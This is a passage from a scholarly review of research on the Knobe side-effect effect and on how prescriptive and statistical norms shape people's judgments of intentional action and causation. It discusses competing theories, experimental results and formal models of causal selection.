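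Hindriks's normative-reason account also starts from the agent's point of view, but adds indifference as a condition. Leaving aside clauses for other cases, he holds that a person brings about a side effect intentionally if she expects it, believes it is a reason against acting, and goes ahead without caring. The chairman in the harm version knows that pollution counts against the program and ignores it. In the help version, he has no such reason to ignore. The terrorist and the woman with the pond take the reason seriously but act on a more important one, so they do not bring about the side effect intentionally. Hindriks thinks this concept is useful because people earn blame by ignoring a reason against an action but earn no praise by ignoring a reason for it.

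He also argues that calling an action intentional describes the agent's frame of mind, so an observer's values should make no difference. On his account, the concept has normative content because it refers to reasons, but observers only report what the agent believed about those reasons and don't have to make their own evaluation.

To test this, Cova wrote two stories in which the agent and the reader disagree about what is good. A young man's racist parents have taught him that non-white people should die, but he has no feelings about them either way. He diverts a runaway trolley to save five white workmen. In one version this kills a black workman on the side track, and the young man says that he should be glad but doesn't care. In the other it also saves a black workman, and he says that he should be sad but doesn't care. By his own standards, only the rescue gives him a reason not to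 act, so Hindriks's account predicts that readers will call the rescue intentional and the death unintentional. Instead, the 83 people who regarded the outcome as a side effect rated the death more intentional, at 4.30 out of 7, than the rescue, at 3.07. Readers did suspect the man of some reluctance to save the black workman, which might explain the low rating for the rescue, but Hindriks would still have to explain why they rated the death higher.

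Cova's second experiment used the original chairmen. Readers hardly agreed that the chairman thought harming the environment was a reason not to start the program (1.65 out of 7, against 1.88 for helping it). Hindriks could reply that they took the question to be whether the harm mattered to the chairman, who says it did not, while Hindriks's account requires only that the chairman knew it *should* have. But readers also disagreed that the chairman thought he should not harm the environment (1.98) or that he thought the harm was bad (2.33). They seem to think he doesn't recognize the harm as a reason against the program, yet they still call it intentional.

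### A default that moves with the norm

In both experiments, the readers' own view of the outcome predicted their answers better than the agent's view did. Knobe's explanation had relied on the readers' view from the start. In 2006 he proposed that the concept of intentional action exists to help people get from "he did something bad" to "he deserves blame." Foreseeing a bad outcome is enough for blame, while praise for a good one requires trying to bring it about, so less is required for a bad outcome to count as intentional. (Kelley, in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, also explains the effect by the concept's purpose, which she takes to be directing evaluative concern toward some of the things people do rather than others.) The first version of Knobe's explanation could not account for the pond case, where the bad outcome was foreseen but not judged intentional.

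The later model, which Knobe developed with the philosopher Dean Pettit, deals with regret. Coffee at 20°C is cold, and beer at the same temperature is not, because people compare each drink with how warm it is supposed to be. Pettit and Knobe suggest that people treat attitudes in the same way. They place the agent's attitude to an outcome on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favor, and compare it with a default, which is roughly the attitude that the agent ought to have. Writing $a$ for the attitude and $d$ for the default, people call the outcome intentional when

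$$a > d$$

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the scale runs from −5 to +5. People should oppose harming the environment and favor helping it, so the default might be −3 for harm and +3 for help. Both chairmen are indifferent, at 0. This is above the default for harm, so the first chairman harms the environment intentionally. It is below the default for help, so the second does not help it intentionally. A chairman who bitterly regrets the harm might be at −4, below the default for harm, and one who is delighted to help might be at +4, above the default for help. In line with this, fewer people say "intentionally" when the chairman regrets the harm, and more do when he is delighted to help.

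Cova also asked readers how much the agent *should* have wanted each outcome, which allows a rough check with real ratings. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Side effect | He wanted it | He should have wanted it | He did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman harms the environment | 3.78 | 1.90 | 5.35 |
| Chairman helps the environment | 1.37 | 4.98 | 1.61 |
| Racist causes the workman's death | 2.84 | 2.16 | 4.30 |
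| Racist saves the workman | 1.96 | 5.41 | 3.07 |

The ratings for "intentionally" are above the midpoint of 4 in the first and third rows, where the agent wants the outcome more than he should, and below it in the other two, where he wants it less than he should. However, Pettit and Knobe think that people also apply "wanted" relative to a default that moves, so the first column is not a neutral measure.

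Knobe concludes from this that the concept is evaluative, because nobody can apply it without a view of what the agent ought to want. Cova agrees that the default shifts but rejects that conclusion. People who call the coffee cold and the beer warm can still tell that they are the same temperature. He thinks "intentionally" is no more a moral word than "cold" is, and that the norm affects how people describe the chairman's attitude but not what they think it is.

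The Nazi law result counts most against the model. Readers presumably think that the executive ought to welcome breaking that law. The default attitude toward breaking it should therefore be high, his indifference should fall below that default, and people should deny that he broke the law intentionally. But most people said that he did. The model also doesn't explain why Jake's poor aim matters less when he shoots his aunt, since he badly wants to hit his target in both stories.

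The philosopher Richard Holton explains the Nazi case by distinguishing between breaking a norm and conforming to one. A person breaks a norm intentionally if they break it knowingly, but they conform to one intentionally only if it guides them, so that they would have acted differently if the norm had been different. For example, someone whose old car can't go above 50 knows that they are keeping to the speed limit, but they aren't doing so intentionally. Both executives know whether their plan breaks or fulfills the law, and neither is guided by it, so the one who breaks it does so intentionally and the one who fulfills it does not. The two chairmen differ in the same way, if there is a norm against harming the environment. On Holton's account, the concept of intentional action depends on norms, but readers only have to notice a norm, not endorse it.

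This account explains other cases less well. No norm forbids selling fewer computers in New Jersey, yet people call that side effect intentional. A chairman who calls the harm unfortunate still knowingly breaks the norm, so the account wrongly predicts that his regret makes no difference. Cova tries to combine the strengths of both accounts by letting any kind of expectation set the default, whether moral, legal or simply what people in the agent's position usually want. When expectations conflict, the one that stands out most sets the default. For the Nazi executive that would be the law, and for the computer company it would be the assumption that presidents like sales to rise. This proposal fits more of the data than any other in his review, but it can fit almost any result unless experimenters establish beforehand which expectation readers have in mind.

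People do not always judge a bad side effect to be more intentional than a good one. Waleszczyński, Obidziński and Rejewska (2021), in *The Problem of Intention and the Evaluative Properties of Effects*, removed the words "I don't care" from the stories and asked 372 students and metro passengers in Warsaw to rate intentionality from −3 to +3. In the original chairman story, people still rated harm as far more intentional than help (2.20 and −0.75). But when a hospital chairman approved a cancer drug that would also cause pneumonia, or also cure it, people leaned toward "not intentionally" in both versions (−0.61 and −0.66). When a company chairman approved a program to help the environment that would also cause losses, or also raise profits, they leaned toward "intentionally" in both (0.57 and 0.63).

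The hospital result is hard for Machery's view to explain, because pneumonia is a cost by anyone's standards. The company result is a problem for Holton's view, because no norm forbids profits that come from helping the environment. Waleszczyński and colleagues conclude that judgments depend on how the value of the side effect compares with the value of the main goal. The moving default might still hold if readers assumed that a hospital chairman hates causing pneumonia and a company chairman likes profits. That is plausible, but the vignettes no longer included the statement of indifference, so we don't know what readers assumed.

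### More than one sense

Nichols and Ulatowski think that readers of the two stories understand the question differently, whereas the explanations so far assume that they understand it in the same way. On their account, "intentionally" can mean "with a motive" or "with foreknowledge." Readers of the harm version tend to choose the second sense and answer yes, because the chairman knew about the harm. Readers of the help version tend to choose the first and answer no, because he had no motive to help. Their evidence is that people explained a yes by what the chairman knew and a no by what he wanted. This account differs from the one on which a word has a descriptive and an evaluative reading, because both senses of "intentionally" are descriptive and morality affects only which one comes to mind.

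This account also has trouble explaining the effect of regret. The chairman who calls the harm unfortunate foresees it just as clearly, so readers who have foreknowledge in mind should still say he caused it intentionally, but most did not. Cova, with Dupoux and Jacob, therefore proposed that the word has three senses: doing something because one wants to, doing it without being forced to, and doing it with full control. People who expect an agent to be against an outcome ask whether he was forced or unwilling. The indifferent chairman was neither, so they say he harmed the environment intentionally, while the woman with the pond acted unwillingly. The proposal also explains judgments about Jake, because a shooting contest makes readers think about control, which he lacks, while the killing of an aunt makes them ask whether he did it unwillingly, which he did not. The proposal was partly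 motivated by informal tests in which Cova questioned groups of friends and most of them disagreed about what the word meant.

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude from their survey that a single true explanation "almost certainly does not exist," because some people do not show the effect and its strength varies between social groups. This does not quite follow, because managers and recent immigrants could apply the same moving default and still answer differently if they expect different things of a chairman.

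### Causes and imagined alternatives

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, propose that the word has a single sense. On their account, people call an outcome intentional to the extent that the agent's attitude toward it caused it, by way of the agent's decision. To judge whether the attitude was a cause, people imagine it being different, and they tend to imagine what is normal or right. In the harm case, a chairman with the proper attitude would have opposed the harm and prevented it by rejecting the program, so the actual chairman's attitude made a difference. In the help case, a chairman with the proper attitude would have wanted to help the environment and started the program too, so the actual chairman's indifference made no difference.

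The definition appears descriptive because it mentions only attitudes and causes. Norms affect judgments of intentionality by affecting judgments of cause, so whether "intentionally" is an evaluative concept depends on whether "cause" is one.

In support of the account, Quillien and German found that ratings of intention closely followed ratings of how far the outcome depended on what the agent wanted, and that people's causal judgments also show a side-effect effect. The account also explains why luck matters. Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* discusses an experiment with machines that dispense gumballs at random. People were more willing to say that a child got a pink gumball intentionally if most of the gumballs in the machine were pink, even though getting one took no skill. When the odds are poor, it is easy to imagine the child wanting a pink gumball and not getting one, so the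 desire seems a weak cause. Quillien admits that a different story is harder to explain. In it, a man stops a nuclear explosion by guessing a ten-digit password, and people say that he prevented it intentionally. Current models of causal judgment do not easily explain why his desire would be a strong cause when the guess was so lucky.

If the Knobe effect comes from the alternatives people imagine, changing those alternatives should change the effect. Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips tested this in *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect* (2024), which reports several preregistered studies of 200 people each. They wrote eight stories about an agent who acts for a selfish purpose, knowing about a side effect but not caring about it. In each story, they varied whether the side effect was good or bad, whether the action broke a norm, and whether things would have turned out well or badly if the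 agent had done nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the agent caused the side effect.

When things would otherwise have turned out well and the agent broke a norm, people saw the agent as more of a cause of harm than of benefit, which is the usual pattern. When things would otherwise have turned out badly and the agent followed the norm, the pattern reversed. In one story, people judged whether Rowena caused her group to catch or miss the bus home. If the group was going to miss it anyway, it is not surprising that she gets more credit for their catching it than blame for their missing it. But Houlihan and colleagues report that whether the agent changed what would have happened does not explain the full pattern.

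These were ratings of cause, not intention, so they show a reversal of the side-effect effect only if the two judgments go together, as Quillien and German claim. They do reveal that the original stories differ in what would have happened without the program, as well as in the goodness of the outcome. Without it, the environment would have been better off in the harm version and worse off in the help version.

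### Which accounts still fit

Blame, conversational caution and inferences about the chairman's character may each contribute to the 59-point gap among people surveyed in the park, but none of them explains all of it. Machery's, Hindriks's and Holton's accounts each fail on cases close to those they were meant to explain. The causal account remains reasonably plausible, as does Cova's broader version of the moving default, with several senses of "intentionally" added to cover skill.

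In both accounts, readers compare the agent's attitude with the one they expected. The accounts differ when the agent's attitude could not have changed the outcome. If a chairman's board will start the program whatever he thinks, his indifference is still above the default attitude toward harm, but it is no longer much of a cause. Quillien and German report some evidence on this point. In their experiment, the influence of a norm on judgments of intention depended on the causal structure of the story, as their theory predicted. That norm concerned what usually happens, so the same test with a moral norm would be more telling. On present evidence, I slightly favor the causal account, because it explains the marksman and the chairman with one sense of "intentional", while the other account requires three.

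## Calling the rule-breaker the cause

The causal account of "intentionally" works only if norms affect what people call a cause. Testing this requires separating the question of whether an outcome would have happened without a factor from the question of which factor people name as the cause. The two questions differ because most outcomes depend on many factors.

Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, describe two cars that crash at an intersection after one goes through a green light and the other through a red one. The crash depended on both cars, but people may be tempted to call only the one that ran the red light the cause. Psychologists use the term causal selection for picking out some of the factors an outcome depended on as its cause or causes. Many philosophers have treated it as a quirk of conversation that has nothing to do with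 causation itself. David Lewis, who analyzed causation in terms of dependence, wrote that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination."

A rule can change which factor people call the cause of an event. In an example from *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Mark is rollerblading on a footpath when a cat startles Lauren, who steps in front of him, and they collide. Most people say the cat caused the accident, but if a rule forbids rollerblading on the path, most say Mark did.

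### The driver, the professor and the two logins

Alicke's study of the driver hiding a present or cocaine was an early sign of this influence. But both drivers are speeding, so the study tests whether disapproval of a motive affects causal ratings, not whether breaking a rule does. Readers also form different impressions of the two men's driving, which complicates the result. Researchers can reduce this second problem by putting two people in the same story and having them do the same thing.

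In 2008, Knobe and Ben Fraser asked readers who caused the problem in the pen case. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, although she has repeatedly emailed reminders of the rule. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. There would have been no problem if either of them had left the pens alone. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, readers tended to agree that Professor Smith caused the problem (5.2 on average) and to disagree that the assistant did (2.8).

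*Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012) explains that the philosopher Julia Driver had suggested that people single out unusual behavior rather than wrong behavior. The detail that professors usually take pens helps test this suggestion. Professor Smith's behavior was wrong but quite usual, and readers still singled him out.

The pen case has no version in which both people may take pens, so it cannot show whether the rule raised the professor's rating, lowered the assistant's, or did both. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger experiment that includes such a version. Alice and Zoe both log in to their company's central computer at nine in the morning. Nobody knows that when two people log in at once, the computer sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. One version has no rule about logging in. In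 another, only Alice may log in during the morning and only Zoe in the afternoon, so that someone is always free to answer the phone.

When there was no policy, 81.5% of readers said that both women caused the email to be sent. When Zoe was breaking the policy, 80.4% (74 of 92) named Zoe alone. The email was empty and did no harm, so people can single out a rule-breaker as the cause even when nothing bad happens. Blame could still explain this result, because a separate group of readers rated Zoe's login −2.0 on a scale from −3 (very blameworthy) to +3 (very praiseworthy), and rated Alice's login, which followed the policy, +1.4.

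A bad outcome had a different effect when nobody broke a rule. When the two logins deleted important customer emails, only 49% of readers said that both women caused it, and 43% said that neither did, up from 11%. People seem reluctant to call someone who has done nothing wrong the cause of a misfortune.

Zoe's violation also made people less likely to call Alice a cause. More than 80% of readers counted her as one when there was no rule, but only about 15% did when Zoe broke one, even though Alice did the same thing in both versions. Part of this drop comes from the answer format, because anyone who named Zoe alone had to leave Alice out. But researchers also find a drop when people rate how strongly each person caused the outcome. In *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, Gill, Kominsky and colleagues describe two well-known effects in cases where an outcome needs both agents.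 If one agent breaks a norm, that agent's causal rating goes up (abnormal inflation) and the other's goes down (causal supersession). In their own study of 1,008 people, the increase was larger and the decrease smaller when both agents broke a norm.

Readers can blame Zoe or Professor Smith, so researchers have also written cases with nobody to blame. In one from *Cause and Norm*, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch it, but the red wire is not. One day both do, and people tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit. Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips later compared stories about people who act immorally with stories about objects that malfunction. Henne and colleagues report that, in both kinds of story, readers tended to name whichever factor broke the norm as the cause. A critic could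 still object that the verbs in such stories make objects sound like agents.

### When either factor is enough

The outcomes in these experiments require both factors, so their causal structure is conjunctive. In a disjunctive structure, either factor is enough. Dana and Lee's fuse would be an example if one heater were enough to blow it, since it would then have blown whether or not Dana broke the rules. In 2017, Thomas Icard, Kominsky and Knobe found that the usual pattern reverses in disjunctive cases, where people rate an abnormal factor as less of a cause than a normal one.

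Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, give the example of an office kitchen that always has sugar but rarely has cream. Cooper enjoys his coffee only with both. When he gets both, people tend to say that the cream explains his happiness. His colleague Diane is happy with either one. When she gets both, people tend to say that the sugar explains her happiness, since sugar is what usually makes her coffee enjoyable.

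In their experiments, presented in 2025, adults first watched "stars" that spun every time, half the time or never when switched on. The experimenters then put two stars on a music box. One kind of box played only if both stars spun, and the other played if at least one did. The adults saw either both stars spin and the music play, or neither star spin and no music play, and chose the star that better explained the result. They chose the star whose behavior was less expected 78% of the time when the result needed both stars to behave as they did, and the star whose behavior was more expected 79% of the time when one star would have been enough.

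A second experiment used stars that worked either three times in four or one time in four, and the figures were 67% and 86%. A third replaced the stars with fans that pushed balls toward a goal, and the figures were 71% and 79%. The 67% was not reliably above chance, but the other figures were. Causal structure made a clear difference in all three experiments.

### What is forbidden and what is unusual

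No rule in these experiments prohibited a star from spinning, and the adults were responding to how likely each event was. Statistical norms, like prescriptive norms, can therefore affect causal selection. The evidence for this is much weaker for people than for objects.

Sytsma and colleagues distinguish what people in a group usually do from what one person usually does. They rewrote the pen case to vary whether professors and assistants usually took pens. Among 151 readers, this made no reliable difference to ratings of who caused the problem. The rule about who may take pens might have hidden an effect of what was usual, so they removed the rule and tested 183 new readers. What the group usually did still made no difference.

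Weak evidence from an earlier comparison had suggested otherwise. Other researchers had noticed after the fact that average ratings of the professor differed between two studies. The participants were students in two different countries, and one study had only 18 of them.

A person's own habits did matter, but in the opposite direction from what a statistical norm would predict. Readers rated someone as *more* of a cause if he usually took pens than if he rarely did. Habit even outweighed permission. An assistant who usually took pens, and was allowed to, got a higher rating than a professor who rarely took them and was not. Sytsma and colleagues had predicted this because they think people use "cause" to say who is responsible, and that a reckless habit makes someone more responsible for what eventually goes wrong.

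A simpler possibility is that someone who takes a pen nearly every time he passes the desk took several more between Monday morning and when the receptionist ran out. Sytsma and colleagues therefore removed the delay from the story, and 198 new readers still gave the habitual pen-taker the higher rating. In a final study, 760 people read about the habits of both the group and each person, and only each person's habits affected their answers.

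### Outcomes that have not happened yet

Readers of these stories have to picture the events, and they judge the cause of something that has already happened. Henne and colleagues changed both features by showing people short videos that stopped before the outcome. In the videos, two balls collide, and one of them heads toward a goal through a forked tube. A paddle either moves or stays where it is. Before each video, the experimenters said either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was supposed to do something other than what it then did. People completed the sentence "________ will cause the ball to reach the goal" by choosing the collision, the paddle, the shape of the tube or some other event.

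In the first experiment, 275 people saw three videos, each once with a rule about the balls and once with a rule about the paddle. They were more likely to choose a factor as the cause when it broke the rule, with odds ratios from 2.7 to 14.1 across videos. (An odds ratio of 6 would raise the share choosing a factor from 30% to 72%.) A second experiment with 359 people and four videos gave ratios from 6.1 to 13.6. In a third, with 365 people, participants also favored whichever event came last, which probably explains some of the variation between videos.

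Each of these people saw the same events under two different rules. In the festival study, that kind of comparison nearly eliminated the influence of the dress code and the green cap, but here the effect of the rules about balls and paddles remained large. These rules concerned events that the outcome depended on, whereas the outcome did not depend on the cap. The experimenters also stated the rule, asked people about it and repeated it before each video, which may have suggested to people that the rule should affect their answers.

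In the fourth experiment, the 211 participants were not told a rule and first watched five videos. Some saw videos in which the balls never collided and the paddle never moved, while others saw the balls always collide and the paddle always move to block the tube. Then everyone saw the balls collide while the paddle stayed still. People tended to choose as the cause whichever factor departed from what they had seen before. For half of the participants, the balls had faces, and the instructions described them as avatars controlled by people. These participants were more inclined to say that one ball hit the other intentionally, but their choice of cause did not reliably differ from that of the other participants.

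Henne and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the effect does not depend on blaming anyone, especially since the outcome had not yet happened. The evidence is good but not conclusive. With 211 people in four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the faces. Participants also held the paddle more responsible for a goal when its failure to move was unusual, though they may have meant only that the paddle was a cause, not that it was answerable for the goal.

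### Children

If the effect begins with moral judgment, young children might single out rule-breakers before they single out other abnormal causes. There is some evidence for this. In 2016, Jana Samland and colleagues told five-year-olds a version of the pen case in which bears may take pens and hedgehogs may not. A bear and a hedgehog each take five of the ten pens, leaving none. The children tended to say that the hedgehog caused the problem, as adults do. Unlike adults, they said so just as often when the hedgehog did not know about the rule. Ozdemir and Walker point out that the children may have matched the bad outcome with the animal that did something bad, without thinking about what the outcome depended on.

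Ozdemir and Walker gave their own tasks, which involve no rules or wrongdoing, to children aged five to seven, with 32 children in each experiment. On one music-box task, 31 of 32 children chose the star whose behavior was more expected, and on another, 30 of 32 did, whether or not the result needed both stars. The children may again have been matching, pairing the star that usually works with the music and the star that usually fails with the silence.

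The children did better with the fans and balls, where they could see how the causes worked. When the result needed both fans, 43% chose the fan whose behavior was less expected, compared with 6% when one fan was enough. So causal structure affected their choices as it did those of adults, although 43% is not a preference for the abnormal cause. Each percentage comes from only about 16 children. Across the three experiments, more than half of the children first answered "both," which was a good answer, and chose one cause only after the experimenter pressed them.

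### Stopping someone who would have stopped it

In a crowded bar, Mike accidentally knocks against a bottle. Jack is about to catch it when Peter pushes him, and the bottle falls and spills. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Peter prevents Jack from preventing the spill. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people usually rate Mike as more of a cause. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues asked whether this difference depends on how normal it would have been for Jack to catch the bottle.

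Their first experiment had 626 participants. In one version, Jack was a skilled juggler and could easily reach the bottle. In another, he was slow and could barely reach it. A second experiment with about 2,000 people used five new stories. In one, paperwork always makes James tired in the afternoon. He orders a coffee after lunch to stay awake, but a barista in a bad mood secretly gives him decaf, and he gets tired. James drinks coffee every day in one version and almost never in the other. The table gives average agreement, from 0 to 1, that each factor caused the outcome.

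| Stories | What would have prevented the outcome | Factor that started it (Mike, the paperwork) | Factor that stopped the prevention (Peter, the barista) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | Normal | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Bottle | Abnormal | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Five new stories | Normal | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Five new stories | Abnormal | 0.73 | 0.71 |

In both experiments, people rated Peter and his counterparts as more of a cause, relative to Mike and his counterparts, when the prevention would have been normal. In the new stories, people even tended to rate Peter's counterparts as the greater cause in that case. Neither Jack's hand nor the caffeine affected the outcome, so people's causal ratings of what happened seem to depend partly on how normal something that did not happen would have been.

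The bottle story is an imperfect test of this, because a skilled juggler would probably have caught the bottle and a slow man might well have missed it. Peter's push therefore made more of a difference in the first version, and readers could have rated him higher for that reason alone. The coffee story is a better test, because James orders the coffee in both versions and only his habits differ. The effect there was strong. Across all five stories, the evidence for the effect was strong in three, moderate in one and weak in one.

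### How secure the findings are

When an outcome needs both factors, people give the rule-breaker a higher causal rating. This is the most secure finding, since researchers who disagree about its explanation have all obtained it. Güver and Kneer, who attribute it to bias, found it with the festival smoker. Sytsma and colleagues, who think it reflects the ordinary meaning of "cause," found it in a story about two employees who crash an unstable mainframe by logging in at the same time, one of them from a terminal that company policy had put off limits.

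Studies have also repeatedly found the lower rating for the other party, but much of the evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers, including Kominsky and Knobe. The experiment with Alice and Zoe gives the finding some independent support. The reversal in disjunctive cases has broader support. Ozdemir and Walker cite four earlier papers that report it, and they found it in three new samples of adults, though only with statistical norms.

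Statistical norms fairly reliably affect causal judgments when the causes are objects. Whether they do when the causes are people is unsettled, because Sytsma and colleagues ran all six of their studies on versions of the pen case, and another story might give a different result. The findings about future outcomes come from one paper, as do those about what is normal in double prevention. There are two papers on children, one about rules and one about likelihood, and no experiment has yet tested the same children on both.

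## How models of causal judgment let norms in

If a fuse blows only when two heaters are on, the power cut depends on Lee's heater as much as on Dana's. Yet people single out Dana as the cause once the house rules forbid her heater, so the rule must somehow affect their judgment. Some psychologists think it changes the alternatives that people imagine when they judge causes. Others think it changes whom people blame, or what they take the word "cause" to mean.

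### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned the idea about imagined alternatives into a formula. They start from two things people might want to know about a possible cause. One is whether it was necessary, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. The other is whether it was sufficient, meaning that it would still have led to the outcome if the circumstances had been somewhat different. They suggest that people imagine the situation repeatedly, and check for necessity or sufficiency depending on what they imagine. The procedure for Dana's heater is as follows.

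1. Imagine her heater on or off. The more normal it is for her heater to be on, the more often people imagine it on.
2. If it is off, leave Lee's heater on, as it really was, and check whether the power stays on. If so, her heater was necessary, and this round scores 1.
3. If it is on, imagine Lee's heater afresh, on or off according to how normal that is, and check whether the fuse blows. If so, her heater was sufficient, and this round scores 1.
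4. After many rounds, take the average score.

Call Dana's heater A and Lee's heater B, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the proportions of rounds in which people imagine each one on. Suppose the fuse can carry only one heater, so that the power cut needs both. In the rounds with Dana's heater off, a proportion $1 - p_A$, the power always stays on and the score is always 1. In the rounds with her heater on, the fuse blows only if Lee's is on too, which adds $p_A p_B$. The total is

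$$\text{score}(A) = (1 - p_A) + p_A p_B = 1 - p_A(1 - p_B)$$

The right-hand version shows that Dana's heater loses points only when people imagine it on, Lee's off and the power still working.

If one heater is instead enough to blow the fuse, rounds with Dana's heater off score 0, because Lee's heater blows the fuse anyway. Rounds with her heater on score 1, because the fuse always blows. Her score is therefore $p_A$.

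Suppose when the rules allow both heaters, people imagine each one on with probability 0.9. In the case that needs both heaters, each scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.91. If a rule against Dana's heater lowers $p_A$ to 0.1, her score rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. Lee's falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, although no rule about Lee has changed. In the case where one heater is enough, the same rule lowers Dana's score from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves Lee's at 0.9.

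Older measures of causal strength do not produce this pattern. One of them subtracts the chance of the outcome without the factor from the chance with it. When the power cut happens only if both heaters are on, Dana's heater scores $p_B$, so a rule about her own heater could not affect that score.

Icard and colleagues designed their measure to fit known findings, including the higher rating for a rule-breaker when an outcome needs both factors. The measure also implied that a rule-breaker should get a *lower* rating when either factor is enough, which nobody had tested. They tested this with four stories about Billy and Suzy, three of them new. In the fourth, taken from an earlier study, the two enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. In some versions the detector needs two people, in others only one, and Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. The researchers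 analyzed answers from 426 participants, who rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. When the outcome needed both people, breaking the rule raised Billy's average rating from 3.37 to 5.61. When one was enough, it lowered his rating from 4.18 to 3.25. A second experiment with 370 people used unlikely events instead of forbidden ones and found the same pattern, with ratings rising from 4.58 to 5.58 when both factors were needed and falling from 4.67 to 3.89 when one was enough.

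The formula predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. With the numbers above, Dana gains only 0.08 while Lee loses 0.72, whereas Billy gained more than two points on a seven-point scale. Different values of $p_A$ and $p_B$ would change the balance, but nobody has measured them. The formula does predict that forbidding Dana's heater will raise her score much more when Lee's is already forbidden, from 0.19 to 0.91, than when Lee's is allowed. This fits the larger increase that Gill and colleagues found when both agents broke a norm.

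### Correlation across imagined possibilities

Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge how closely the factor and the outcome go together across them, rather than checking for necessity and sufficiency. In simple cases like the fuse, this amounts to a correlation, which is 1 if the two always occur together and are always absent together, and 0 if they are unrelated.

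Take 100 imagined evenings on which the fuse blows only if both heaters are on. If the rules allow both heaters, both are on for 81 evenings, Dana's alone for 9, Lee's alone for 9, and neither for 1. If a rule forbids Dana's, both are on for 9 evenings, Dana's alone for 1, Lee's alone for 81, and neither for 9. Her heater is now an excellent guide to whether the power fails. It fails on 9 of the 10 evenings when her heater is on, and on none of the other 90. Lee's heater is a poor guide, because it is on for 90 evenings and the power fails on only 9 of them. In general, if people imagine the two heaters independently, the correlation for Dana's is

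$$r(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p_B(1 - p_A)}{1 - p_A p_B}}$$

If one heater is enough, the formula is the same, but with $1 - p_A$ and $1 - p_B$ in place of $p_A$ and $p_B$. The table compares the two models, using 0.9 for a heater the rules allow and 0.1 for one they forbid.

| Heaters needed to blow the fuse | Rule | Necessity and sufficiency: Dana | Necessity and sufficiency: Lee | Correlation: Dana | Correlation: Lee |
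|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Allows both | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Both | Forbids Dana's | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Either | Allows both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Either | Forbids Dana's | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

When either heater is enough, the models agree about Dana but not about Lee. The rule against Dana's heater doesn't change Lee's score in one model but triples it in the other. The evidence is mixed. Icard and colleagues cite an experiment in which Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads or if two dice total more than a certain number. People gave the coin about the same rating as a cause of the win whether the dice were likely or unlikely to exceed that number. But Quillien and Lucas cite a later study by Adam Morris and colleagues in which people rated a factor higher when the other one was unlikely.

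To separate the models more clearly, Quillien and Lucas ran games of chance. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and needs at least three colored balls to win. Two of the urns contain one colored ball in ten, and the other two contain nine in ten. The player draws four colored balls, so no single draw is necessary for the win. Here, the necessity-sufficiency model favors the likely draws, while the correlation model favors the unlikely ones. The 37 participants agreed more that the player won because of the unlikely draws (6.45 out of 9) than because of the likely ones (5.35).

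In another game, the player drew from three urns, with 5%, 50% and 95% chances of a colored ball, and needed two colored balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, people gave the highest causal rating to the 50% urn (6.52, against 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn). The correlation model predicts this because in many imagined rounds the 5% urn fails and the 95% urn succeeds, so the draw from the 50% urn decides the game. The necessity-sufficiency model wrongly predicts the highest rating for the 95% urn.

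When the player missed on the 95% urn and won with the other two, a different group gave the 5% urn a higher rating than the 50% urn (7.65 against 6.36). The odds had not changed, only what had happened. Quillien and Lucas explain this with a rule that Lucas and Charles Kemp had developed for how people answer "what if" questions. Each time people imagine an alternative, they keep a given fact as it was with probability $s$, and otherwise imagine it afresh according to its ordinary probability $q$. They therefore imagine something that did happen with frequency

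$$p = s + (1 - s)q$$

An $s$ of 0.73 fitted the experiments best. With that value, a draw that had a 5% chance of success and actually succeeded would succeed in about 74% of imagined rounds.

The necessity-sufficiency model did slightly better in a game where the player needed one orange and one purple ball. The correlation model did better in a pinball game with 357 participants, where even the usual direction of a flipper that the ball never reached had a small effect on causal ratings. Overall, the correlation model has the better record, but another version of the necessity-sufficiency model might do better, since Icard and colleagues left open exactly how people assess sufficiency and Quillien and Lucas tested only one version. Because nobody in these games broke a rule, the results are evidence about how people use imagined alternatives but leave open how a prohibition affects which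 ones they imagine.

### Why a rule changes what people imagine

Neither model's formula includes a moral term. The house rules affect either model's output only by lowering $p_A$, and it is not obvious why they should lower it. If $p_A$ were an estimate of how likely Dana was to switch on her heater, a rule would matter only as evidence about her behavior, and a tenant who ignored it every evening would have a high $p_A$.

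People do not seem to judge causes by likelihood alone. Icard and colleagues describe a version of the pen case, tested by Roxborough and Cumby, in which assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors are not allowed to but always do. Someone concerned only with likelihood would expect the professor to take a pen and the assistant not to, so both models would pick the assistant as the cause for doing the surprising thing. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

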